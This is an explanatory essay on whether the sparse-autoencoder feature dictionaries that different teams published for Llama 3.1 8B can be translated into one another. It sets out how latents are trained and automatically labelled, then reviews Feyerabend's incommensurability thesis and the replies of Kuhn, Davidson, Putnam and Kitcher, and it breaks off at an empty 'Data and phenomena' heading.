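# Can the feature dictionaries that different teams make for one AI model be translated into one another?

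## What is a feature dictionary, and how do its entries get their labels?

A feature dictionary is a list of the parts into which researchers break an AI model's internal activity, with a short description of each part. A dictionary for a language model can have a few thousand entries or several million. One entry might be labeled "third-person feminine pronouns" and another "web links with query parameters". Feature dictionaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure as three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

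Researchers have not agreed on how to break a model's activity into features. Several teams have published dictionaries for the same model, and the entries do not match one to one. If one team reports an entry for deception and another team's dictionary has nothing like it, the teams may disagree about the model, or they may have divided the same activity differently. To find out which, someone would have to translate one dictionary's entries into the other's. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that rival scientific theories may share no neutral language in which to compare them, and the same may be true of feature dictionaries.

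### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a model from Meta that anyone can download, keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token and updates that list in 32 successive layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the list, which researchers call the residual stream.

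An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one place, or site, in this process. The residual stream after layer 15 is one site, and the output of the MLP in layer 23 is another.

The MLP also has hidden units, called neurons. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 in this model, one per neuron, applies a non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to 4,096. The neurons seem like the natural parts to study. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons*, a collection of text snippets that strongly activate them, explains that networks tend to align important features with single neurons because the function acts on each number separately.

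A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving features overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of an activation, and it can be present more or less strongly.

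Bricken's team, at the AI company Anthropic, therefore looked for directions. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on eight billion activations from that one layer, and argued that the entries were easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that similar features in different models favoured the first view. This matters for translation because two dictionaries ought to converge as methods improve if they list real parts of the model, but need not if they are only convenient summaries.

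### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that Bricken and colleagues used, and that most later dictionaries rest on, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few pieces at a time. Write a(x) for the activation at the chosen site on input x. The encoder turns it into a list of m strengths:

h(x) = ReLU(W a(x) + c)

Training sets the matrix W and the offsets c, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

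â(x) = D h(x) + b = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ + b

Each column dⱼ of the matrix D is a decoder direction, the vector that entry j adds when it fires, and b is a constant offset. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call the pair (hⱼ, dⱼ) a latent, where hⱼ determines when the entry fires and how strongly, and dⱼ is the direction it stands for. They use "feature" only for the property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every latent captures a property of the model.

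Most dictionaries have many more latents than the activation has numbers, so the same activation has many possible reconstructions. A rule in favour of sparsity, meaning few active latents, chooses among them. The original version adds a charge for activity to the reconstruction error, and training minimises the sum:

loss = ‖a(x) − â(x)‖² + λ (h₁(x) + … + hₘ(x))

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The direction vectors have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate. A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps only the K largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero.

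A toy example shows how much the description of an activation depends on the rule. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activation exactly, with strengths 3 and 4. The third rebuilds it exactly alone, with strength 5. The activation itself gives no reason to choose one description over the other. The L1 penalty selects the single latent because its strength of 5 is less than the other two's total of 3 + 4 = 7, and TopK with K = 1 selects it because only one latent can be active. A dictionary without the third direction would fit this activation equally well but represent it as two things happening at once.

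He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained TopK SAEs with K = 50 and then replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, a variant called JumpReLU. The ranking keeps a latent from firing if fifty others are more active, whereas the threshold depends only on the latent's own activation. Both versions reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. When He and colleagues substituted one of their reconstructions at layer 15 of the base model, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.162.

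Teams usually train a separate SAE for each site, but *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a single SAE trained on residual stream activations from every layer. Researchers also use two relatives of the SAE, the transcoder and the crosscoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a sparse set of latents, so its entries describe what the MLP does to that input. A crosscoder learns one set of latents shared across several sites or models, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each site or model.

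### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent numbers but no label. Latent 7,041 of an invented dictionary, for example, is a row of numbers in W and a column of numbers in D. Another language model, called the explainer, usually writes the label afterwards. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI built an open pipeline to produce such labels, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Latent 7,041 would pass through it as follows.

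1. Software runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records where the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, mostly web text, in stretches of 256. Suppose latent 7,041 fires on a few hundred of them, most strongly on "delayed" in "the 8:15 to Leeds is delayed", on "postponed" in "launch postponed until Friday", and on "pushed back" in "kick-off pushed back an hour".

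2. The software selects examples and puts them in a prompt. He and colleagues sent the explainer the 20 strongest. Paulo and colleagues sent 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, drawn from the latent's whole range of strengths. Markers surround the firing tokens, and a list of their strengths follows each snippet. The instructions ask for a concise description of what the examples share and forbid a list of alternatives.

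3. The explainer, in their case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, replies with a phrase. Here it might be "words announcing that a scheduled event will happen later than planned". That phrase is the automatic label.

4. A judge model then receives the label and a fresh set of snippets, five at a time and without markers, and answers 1 or 0 for each: does this text contain the thing described? In the main tests of Paulo and colleagues the latent fired on 100 of the snippets, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and stayed silent on the other 100. If the judge accepts 84 of the first hundred and rejects 94 of the second, it is right on 178 of 200, and the label's detection score is 0.89. Guessing would earn about 0.5.

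Some latents never fire on the sample text, so the explainer has nothing to describe. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent per layer did not fire on any of the ten million tokens. The share fell to 1 per cent with text closer to the SAE's training data.

For latents in that dictionary that fired, the median detection score was 0.74, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. So a typical label helps a judge predict when its latent fires, but the judge still misclassifies about one snippet in four.

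Detection tests only whether a label picks out the right passages. In another test, which Paulo and colleagues call fuzzing, the judge sees passages with particular tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. In simulation, an older method from OpenAI, the judge predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the real values. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection.

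Checking labels costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200, and that of detection scoring with 100 snippets per latent at $588 per hundred thousand latents, roughly thirty times as much per latent. That may be one reason many published labels have no score. In newer labelling methods, more effort goes into the phrase itself. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several AI agents to propose, split and refine explanations for a single neuron.

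### Four dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B

Anyone can explore many of these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by the engineer Johnny Lin, where users can search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Recent additions include SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The site has also brought back plain neurons. A November 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million of them for nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

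Llama 3.1 8B is older than most of the newly added models, but several teams have independently made dictionaries for it. It comes in two versions, a base model that continues text and an Instruct model trained further to follow requests. For the base model, Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page lists Llama Scope, from He and colleagues at Fudan University, and a release by EleutherAI. For the Instruct model, Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page lists dictionaries by Andy Arditi. The interpretability company Goodfire published another dictionary for the Instruct model and split the details between a model card, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, and a post, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

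| Publisher | Model | Site | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity rule | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Llama Scope) | Base | All 32 layers: residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 32,768 or 131,072 | TopK with K = 50, then a threshold | GPT-4o for a sample in the paper; gpt-4o-mini on Neuronpedia |
| EleutherAI | Base | Residual stream and MLP; layers 23 and 29 among them | 262,144 | Multi TopK (trained for more than one K) | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
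| Andy Arditi | Instruct | Residual stream; layers 11, 15 and 19 among them | 131,072 | Listed only as "standard" | gemini-2.0-flash |
| Goodfire | Instruct | Layer 19 | Not on the model card | About 91 active per token; design based on an Anthropic recipe of April 2024 | Goodfire, through its own software kit |

The neuron basis, which uses the model's own hidden units as a dictionary, would be a fifth row. The laboratory Transluce has published an explainer model for the 8B Llama.

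Dictionaries for the same layer can differ in size, so their entries can't always be matched one to one. Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary by EleutherAI for the residual stream after layer 29, and Llama Scope has one for the same layer. Both describe the same 4,096 numbers, but EleutherAI's has 262,144 latents and Llama Scope's has at most 131,072. Any mapping from the larger to the smaller must therefore send several entries to one or leave some out.

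The training text differs too. Goodfire used a million chat conversations, while Arditi and He and colleagues used general text collections, the Pile and SlimPajama respectively. Before release, Goodfire also removed latents it judged toxic. The interface that supplied its labels is no longer maintained, according to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

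The difference between the base and Instruct models may be less of an obstacle. He et al. took the SAE they had trained on layer 15 of the base model and inserted it into the Instruct model. On chat data, the prediction loss rose by 0.090, which was less than the rise in the base model. They warn that this may be because errors matter less in chat tasks.

The labels describe different kinds of things. Neuronpedia labels latent 12 of a Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15 "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". One of Arditi's latents at the same layer has the label ["you are"](#), and Neuronpedia labels another of his, at layer 19, "Code/Technical documentation". The first label names a subject, the second repeats a pair of words, and the third names a type of document. Zhengfu He and colleagues, who made Llama Scope, hoped that open SAEs would serve as "a common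 language for researchers", but a reader comparing two of these dictionaries would still need a way to translate between them.

### What a translation could preserve

A translation maps the entries of one dictionary to entries, or combinations of entries, of another while keeping some property the same. Suvorikova and colleagues list four properties for comparing two latents: their directions, their firing patterns, their effects on the model's output, and the explanations attached to them. The invented latent for delays shows how these properties differ.

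A translation that preserves direction matches latent 7,041 with an entry in the other dictionary that adds nearly the same vector to the rebuilt activation. Comparing the vectors requires no text or labels, but they can be compared directly only when both dictionaries describe the same site in the model, because vectors from different sites lie in different spaces.

A translation between dictionaries can match entries by their directions or by the tokens they fire on. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that neither kind of match implies the other, even when both SAEs rebuild every activation perfectly. Suppose one dictionary has an entry for delayed trains, the other has an entry for delayed flights, and both entries add the same "delay" vector. Their directions match exactly, but they never fire together. Two entries can also fire on exactly the same inputs and have directions at right angles.

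To find a latent's effect, a researcher subtracts its contribution, hⱼ(x)dⱼ, from the activation, runs the rest of the model, and records how the next-token predictions change. A latent can have a clear effect even when its firing pattern is hard to describe. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the label written from the texts on which it fires scored only 0.6 on detection.

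The meaning of the label is the property that most users see. By this measure, a translation succeeds if labels such as "words announcing that a scheduled event will happen later than planned" and "postponements and rescheduling" mean the same thing, even if their latents behave differently. Suvorikova and colleagues leave this comparison out of their mathematics. Unlike the other three, it requires a judgement about language. Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search that depend on different properties. A user who types in a phrase gets latents whose labels resemble it in meaning, and a user who pastes in a passage gets latents that fire on it.

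## What did Feyerabend claim about observation and rival theories, and what have critics answered?

Two scientists can accept the same sentence and mean different things by it. Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) argued that this happens when one very general theory replaces another, even in reports of what scientists see. Observation is called theory-laden if the content of a report depends on the theory the observer uses to interpret it. Feyerabend concluded that some rival theories have no neutral observation language, meaning a vocabulary that can state the evidence without presupposing either theory.

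Feyerabend's main claim was that scientists' explanatory theories fix what their observation reports mean, so the reports change meaning when scientists replace those theories. He developed the idea in his 1951 doctoral thesis in Vienna and published a condensed version, *An Attempt at a Realistic Interpretation of Experience*, in 1958. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* quotes the claim in full.

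Feyerabend was arguing against positivism, by which he meant any view that theories merely order the data of experience. Some positivists took theories to be tools for prediction that describe nothing. Others, such as Rudolf Carnap, thought theoretical terms have meaning, but only through their links to observation. On both views, the observation language must have meaning before any theory is introduced and must keep that meaning when theories change. Feyerabend called this the stability thesis.

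### The trained response and the meaning

Feyerabend separated how an observer comes to say a sentence from what the sentence means. He set four conditions for a class of simple sentences to count as observation sentences. In a suitable situation, an observer must be able to decide whether to accept or reject each sentence. The decision must come fairly quickly, and nearly all observers must make the same one. It must also depend causally on the situation, not just on the sentence or the observer's state of mind.

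"Steam is coming from the kettle" meets all four conditions. People who look at the kettle will agree within a second or so, and they will change their answer when it cools. A psychologist could record all this without understanding a word of the language. Feyerabend wrote such a record as a set of five items, [C, A, S, F, R], which he called the "characteristic" of the language. C is the observers, A the sentences and S the situations. The function F links each sentence to the series of states an observer goes through in deciding on it, and R links situations to acceptance or rejection. The characteristic fully describes how people use the sentences, but determining what the sentences assert requires a separate interpretation.

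In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend named this the pragmatic theory of observation and defended it by comparing people with instruments. Someone can watch a voltmeter's needle and understand every process inside the device without knowing that it shows voltage, because knowing that takes a theory of electricity. A new theory can also change what is being measured. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies gave off, treated weights before and after combustion as measures of phlogiston lost or added. Later chemists interpreted the same kind of weighing differently. It is accepted that scientists can reinterpret their instruments, and Feyerabend saw no reason to treat human observers differently. A strong sensation may almost force someone to say "I am in pain", but it doesn't settle what "pain" means.

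Feyerabend thought the meanings of everyday words also depend on theory. People once objected that the earth could not be round because anyone on the far side would fall off. The objection makes sense only if "down" names one fixed direction in space. Newton's physics has no such direction, so a Newtonian has to use "down" for motion towards some centre, such as the centre of the earth. A Newtonian and someone with the older view will both say "the stone is moving down" when they see the same stone fall. Feyerabend held that they are making different statements, and that anyone who accepts Newton's physics has to give up the older one.

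The 1958 paper's further argument against stable meanings starts from the claim that using any language involves assuming something about the world. For example, a person who counts objects and reports "twelve" assumes that the objects are separate and can be lined up, and that the order of counting makes no difference. Either assumption could turn out to be false. But if the meanings in an observation language never change in response to research, then research did not produce these assumptions and can never overturn them. Feyerabend concluded that the positivists' observation language rested on metaphysics, which they had wanted to do without.

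The comparison with instruments gives good reason to think that a trained response does not determine what a sentence means. To show that theories supply the meaning, Feyerabend needed a second premise, which he developed from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. This premise is that a term has no meaning apart from its use in a context, and that in science the context is a theory. Much of the later criticism is about this premise and its consequences.

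### How rivals lose logical contact

In his 1962 paper, Feyerabend used this view of observation to argue against the standard accounts of scientific progress. Ernest Nagel held that a newer theory absorbs an older one when the older laws follow logically from the newer ones. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain a law is to deduce it from something more general. Both accounts require the key terms to keep their meanings throughout the deduction. Motterlini (2007), in *P. K. Feyerabend*, describes the paper as Feyerabend's departure from the foundationalist view that experience gives knowledge a fixed base.

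His argument has five steps.

1. A term gets its meaning from the principles that govern its use in a theory.
2. Some rival theories rest on principles that cannot both be true.
3. A sentence that occurs in both theories therefore makes a different statement in each.
4. Logical relations hold between statements and not between strings of words. So a statement in one theory neither follows from a similar-looking statement in the other nor contradicts it.
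5. This applies to predictions as well. The newer theory cannot explain the older one's successes by deducing them, and it cannot refute the older one by deducing the opposite.

Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1977 that by incommensurability he meant "deductive disjointedness, and nothing else".

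In an ordinary conflict between theories, by contrast, it is easy to say what the disagreement is. Galileo assumed that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. Newton's law of gravitation implies that the acceleration weakens slightly with height, by about three parts in 100,000 over 100 metres. The two laws disagree about the size of one quantity, the acceleration, so they are strictly inconsistent, although no instrument of the time could have shown it.

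The medieval theory of impetus is a harder case. Aristotle had taught that anything in motion needs a mover, so it was puzzling that a stone keeps going after it leaves the hand. Impetus theorists answered that the hand gives the stone an inner force, the impetus, which air and gravity gradually use up. In empty space nothing would use it up, so the stone would keep moving at constant speed, just as it would under Newton's first law.

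Feyerabend looked for something in Newton's theory that could be impetus. Momentum, mass times velocity, has the right size, but it is a result of the motion, while impetus is its cause. A Newtonian force would be a cause, but it has the wrong size, because by Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a body moving at constant velocity is zero, while its impetus must be greater than zero. One could instead leave both concepts unchanged and add the factual claim that wherever there is momentum, there is an equal amount of impetus. An impetus theorist could accept this claim, but a Newtonian could not, because in Newton's theory a body moving at constant velocity through empty space needs nothing to push it.

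One objection is that the calculation with F = ma proves nothing, because "force" means different things to Newton and the impetus theorists. Feyerabend replied that anyone who pursued this objection would establish his own conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the result with the sentence "The ball fell down". On an Aristotelian reading, it means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place. On a Newtonian reading, it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre of mass. Suppose one theorist predicts that the ball will fall down and the other that it will not. If Feyerabend is right, their predictions do not contradict each other, although they appear to, because the event one denies is not the event the other asserts.

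"Temperature" is a more contentious example, because physicists kept the word and most of the measurements. Classical thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by means of an ideal engine that runs between a hotter and a colder level and works equally well in reverse:

T₁ : T₂ = Q₁ : Q₂

Q₁ is the heat that the engine takes in at the hotter level, and Q₂ is the heat that it gives off at the colder one. Thermodynamics also assumes that the ratio is the same whatever substance the engine uses. Feyerabend stated, without giving the proof, that the definition and this assumption together imply the second law of thermodynamics with no exceptions. In the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules and temperature reflects their average energy. Because the molecules move at random, a little heat will occasionally pass from cold to hot. The second law then holds only statistically,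 and nothing in the kinetic theory has exactly the property that the older definition describes.

Nagel had already considered the suggestion that physicists redefined the word. He answered that the kinetic theory would then yield a law with the old wording but a new meaning, which would not be a reduction of the old law. Feyerabend agreed that the meaning would be new but, unlike Nagel, thought this was a normal and desirable part of progress.

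Feyerabend was less patient with the complaint that people who know nothing about molecules understand perfectly well what it means for milk to have a temperature of 10 °C. He agreed that they have a concept of temperature, and said that a physicist may sometimes use it too. But he argued that no one can consistently use both concepts in one argument, for instance the molecular one in the theory and the everyday one in the reports that test it.

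### Which theories the argument covers

Feyerabend did not think that every difference of vocabulary makes theories incommensurable. He set three conditions.

The theories must be universal. Someone can test "all ravens are black" by looking at ravens, but to test Newton's theory of gravitation, a physicist first has to use further assumptions to derive lower-level laws from it, and then test those laws. Feyerabend thought that only theories tested in this indirect way are comprehensive enough to change what people take the world to contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he excluded even the change from an earth-centred to a sun-centred astronomy, because a theory of the planets is not a theory of everything. However, he allowed in a footnote to his 1962 paper that the same difficulty can arise even for simple generalisations.

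People must also read the theories realistically, as descriptions of the world. Instrumentalists take a theory to be a device for making predictions, and devices cannot contradict each other. Feyerabend admitted that his argument does not apply to someone who reads theories this way. But he complained that instrumentalists tend to treat only the new theory as a device, while still believing the principles built into the old vocabulary, whose only advantage is that they are familiar.

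Feyerabend's realism was largely advice to scientists. In *Feyerabend's Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s*, Tsou calls it a methodological ideal, under which scientists should read theories as descriptions because conflicts between descriptions lead to criticism. The incommensurability thesis therefore depends partly on a choice about how to read theories. People who don't read them as descriptions can use two rival theories, each where it predicts well, without facing incommensurability.

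Finally, the principles behind the two vocabularies must be inconsistent. A difference in meaning is not enough. Botany and music theory have different vocabularies but are compatible, because neither rules out anything in the other. In 1970 Feyerabend put the condition more strongly, saying that one theory's rules for forming concepts must forbid the basic concepts of the other. He thought the concept of mass met this condition. In classical physics a body's mass belongs to the body alone, whereas in relativity, as he understood it, mass is a relation between the body and a frame of reference, and no definition in relativistic terms exactly reproduces the classical concept.

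### The Brownian motion test

Feyerabend argued that an incommensurable rival can expose a theory to tests it would otherwise escape. His example, which he owed to the physicist David Bohm, is Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Readers have often taken him to mean nearly the opposite, that nobody can compare incommensurable theories.

By the strict second law of thermodynamics, no machine can keep running just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. But a Brownian particle does this when it uses heat from the fluid around it to keep moving against the fluid's resistance. The particle therefore refutes the law, though people had watched such particles for decades without noticing that they did.

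Feyerabend argued that no one could have noticed this with thermodynamics alone, because the necessary measurements are beyond experiment. An experimenter would have had to follow the particle's exact path, to work out its changes in energy and the work it did against the fluid, and at the same time measure the heat in the surrounding fluid precisely enough to show that it supplied the difference.

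The refutation came by way of the kinetic theory. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far a particle should drift if random molecular collisions push it about. The average squared displacement along one direction grows in proportion to the time:

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

D is a constant that depends on the fluid's temperature and viscosity, the size of the particle and the number of molecules in a standard amount of substance. A particle should therefore typically drift twice as far in four minutes as in one. Jean Perrin measured the displacements under a microscope and found that they matched Einstein's prediction. The jittering was already familiar, but it counted as evidence against the second law only after this confirmation.

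The example raises a difficulty that Feyerabend acknowledged in a footnote, crediting the philosopher Herbert Feigl. A crucial experiment decides between two theories, but if every report of the result means something different in each theory, it is unclear what the theories make conflicting predictions about.

Feyerabend answered with the pragmatic theory of observation. Suppose a robot has no senses but has a theory built into it, along with information about the starting conditions. Suppose also that people who don't know the theory have learned to find their way about in the same surroundings. The theory is a good instrument of prediction if the robot behaves as the people do, whatever either of them means by a sentence. So two theories can compete over which of them gets the people's responses right.

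Feyerabend conceded that the criterion privileges the trained observers, but he saw no better one. This privilege is awkward because he also believed that theories influence perception and behaviour. The trained response serves much of the purpose that the positivists intended for a neutral observation language, though it carries no meaning of its own. Gentile (2007) considers Feyerabend's whole career and argues that he was eventually forced to return to the approach of the old empiricists.

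### Why he wanted rivals kept in play

Feyerabend concluded from the Brownian case that scientists who allow only one theory at a time will miss some counterevidence, because they need another theory to recognize it. He therefore attacked the rule that a new theory must agree with the established theory in its field. If two conflicting theories both fit all the known facts, the rule eliminates the newer one only because the other "was there first".

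Feyerabend also argued that a theory without rivals tends to look better than it is. People build their instruments around it, teach its vocabulary to children and put awkward results aside for later. His example was the belief in witchcraft, which had entered common speech and which, he said, no direct confrontation with the facts could have removed. He called variety of opinion "a methodological necessity for the sciences". In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), he complained of social scientists who had taken the opposite lesson from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn and hoped to make their field scientific by reducing its comprehensive theories to one.

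The Brownian case supports the general advice to keep rival theories better than it supports the special claim about incommensurable ones. The kinetic theory helped because it predicted something measurable that nobody had thought to look for, and a rival that shared all its concepts with thermodynamics might have done the same. It is also a single case, picked because the rival won, so it is weak evidence of how often keeping a rival theory is worth the effort.

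Feyerabend made his claims about observation and meaning before his views changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* dates a reversal to 1967, when he stopped wanting science to correct everyday language and began wanting to protect everyday language from science. Tsou puts more weight on a change around 1970, when Feyerabend, influenced by John Stuart Mill, extended his argument from rival theories within science to rival traditions in society.

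### Kuhn's version

Kuhn also began to describe theories as incommensurable in 1962, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. At first he meant that scientists on either side of a revolution work on different problems, judge solutions by different standards, use different concepts and in some sense live in different worlds. Over the next thirty years he narrowed this to a claim about classification.

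Kuhn's later argument that rival theories can't be fully translated into each other rests on what he called the no-overlap principle. Within one vocabulary, two kinds can share members only if one includes the other. "Animal" includes "dog", for example, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. After a scientific revolution, scientists sort the same objects into kinds that cut across the old ones. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" is correct in Copernicus's vocabulary but makes no sense in Ptolemy's, where the sun is one of the planets.

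An astronomer today could list the bodies that Ptolemy called planets but, according to Kuhn, couldn't add Ptolemy's "planet" to the modern vocabulary as a second kind of thing. Kinds come with laws and expectations about their members, so the sun would then fall under two conflicting sets of laws.

Kuhn thought incommensurability affects only a small group of terms that people learn together, such as "force" and "mass", and that most of the language keeps its meaning. The followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could both predict where Mars would be on a given night and check whose prediction was closer. Feyerabend thought that a change in universal theory affects every statement derived from it, which leaves no neutral statements of this kind. Kuhn also used the shift from Ptolemy to Copernicus as a standard example of incommensurability, but Feyerabend did not consider it an example.

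Kuhn's remedy was to learn the other vocabulary as a second language. As a graduate student he had found Aristotle's physics absurd until he saw that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. No single modern word covers the same range, but a modern reader can learn how Aristotle's terms relate to one another and use them as he did, while keeping them separate from modern terms. Kuhn had once called this a special kind of translation, but he later withdrew that description and insisted that a person can become bilingual without being able to translate.

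### Concepts and standards

Philosophers now distinguish two claims that Kuhn originally did not separate. Taxonomic incommensurability is a mismatch of concepts, like the one over "planet". Methodological incommensurability is the lack of a common standard for judging theories. For example, many physicists at first rejected Newton's theory of gravitation because it did not explain why bodies attract each other. They understood the theory but, unlike the Newtonians, thought that a theory of motion had to explain the attraction.

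Kuhn listed several values that guide the choice of a theory, including accuracy, simplicity, scope, consistency and fruitfulness. Scientists can share all of these values and still weigh them differently, and he did not think any formula could settle such disagreements. Learning the other side's language won't settle them either. Two people who sort the world into different kinds have a separate problem, and agreeing on standards won't help them, at least until they notice the difference.

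### Davidson: could a language be impossible to translate?

The best-known criticism of incommensurability is Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson took incommensurable theories to be languages that nobody can translate into each other, and argued that this notion is incoherent.

Davidson first considered complete failure of translation. Suppose someone claims that the speakers of an alien language hold a largely true theory of the world, but that nobody can express any of it in English. Davidson's model for explaining truth was a kind of sentence that the logician Alfred Tarski had made famous: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. This explains what it takes for the German sentence to be true by using its English translation. Davidson thought that without translation, we could not make sense of the claim that the alien theory is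 true, or even have good reason to regard the aliens' noises as a language.

Davidson gave a different argument about partial failures of translation. To interpret people, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If somebody points at a cat and says "dog", the listener can suppose either that the speaker has a false belief about the animal or that the speaker uses the word differently. Davidson held that the evidence never forces a sharp division between these two explanations, so nobody can say that two people have different concepts rather than just different opinions.

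Hilary Putnam made a related charge in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He wrote that it is incoherent to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then to describe them at length in modern English.

Kuhn's point about second languages partly answers Davidson and Putnam, who assume that whoever understands a theory can translate it. Feyerabend had already denied this in a 1962 footnote about the worry that people will always need the old language to introduce the new one. He noted that children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and that philosophers should be able to do the same. On this view, a historian who explains Aristotle in English is teaching readers a language and extending their English. In 1987 Feyerabend replied directly to Putnam that he meant only relatively rare, large-scale changes of outlook, so everyday explanations of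 foreign ideas do not count against him.

Davidson's second argument is harder to answer, as the two concepts of temperature show. Feyerabend thought that the strict second law was part of what "temperature" meant, so anyone who gives up the law has changed the concept. One could just as well say that physicists held a false belief about temperature and corrected it. In 1965 Feyerabend offered a criterion: the new theory must introduce rules that change the system of classes itself, so that the old concepts apply to nothing. This works well for impetus, which doesn't exist in Newton's theory. The answer for temperature is much less obvious, and most physicists would probably say that the kinetic theory explained what temperature is.

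### Can two theories be about the same things?

If the predictions of two theories can't contradict each other, it is hard to see why anyone has to choose between them. Israel Scheffler argued in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967) that two theories can contradict each other even if their terms differ in meaning, as long as those terms refer to the same things. He relied on the old distinction between a term's sense and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one astronomer says the morning star has an atmosphere and another says the evening star has none, they cannot both be right.

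That leaves the question of how a term in a mistaken theory can refer to anything. Putnam argued in the 1970s that people usually attach a word to something they are in causal contact with, such as a sample of gold or whatever makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, and that the word keeps referring to that thing even if their description of it is wrong. If "temperature" instead referred to whatever exactly fits the thermodynamic definition, it would refer to nothing, because nothing in nature fits exactly. On Putnam's account, Niels Bohr's early and late theories are about the same electrons, even though they describe them very differently. Likewise, both accounts of heat are about the quantity that thermometers track, and the older one contains an error about it.

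This is the strongest objection to the example of temperature, and it probably applies to mass as well. It is weaker against impetus and phlogiston. No force pushes a stone through empty space, and burning bodies do not give off phlogiston, so in each case the two theories have nothing to share. Feyerabend also answered the worry about choosing between theories. He argued that two theories can be rivals without formally contradicting each other, because if one of them is true, the central terms of the other "will possess zero magnitude, or zero denotation". For example, Newton's theory and the impetus theory cannot both be true, although no sentence of one is the negation of a sentence of the other.

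In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), Philip Kitcher tried to extend the appeal to reference to the difficult cases. He suggested that a term can refer to different things on different occasions. When Joseph Priestley described how it felt to breathe the "dephlogisticated air" he had prepared, the phrase referred to oxygen, because that was the gas he had breathed. When he used it to mean air with its phlogiston removed, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. A modern chemist can work out what Priestley was referring to each time he used the phrase, and which of his statements were true.

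In 1983 Kuhn accepted that this procedure works but denied that it is translation. He argued that Priestley had one concept, whereas Kitcher's version turns a single phrase into "oxygen" in one place and something else in another, so a reader can no longer see why Priestley thought his statements belonged together. Whether Kuhn or Kitcher is right depends on the reader's purpose. The references are enough to find out which of Priestley's claims were true, but following his reasoning requires the concept.

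### Data and phenomena

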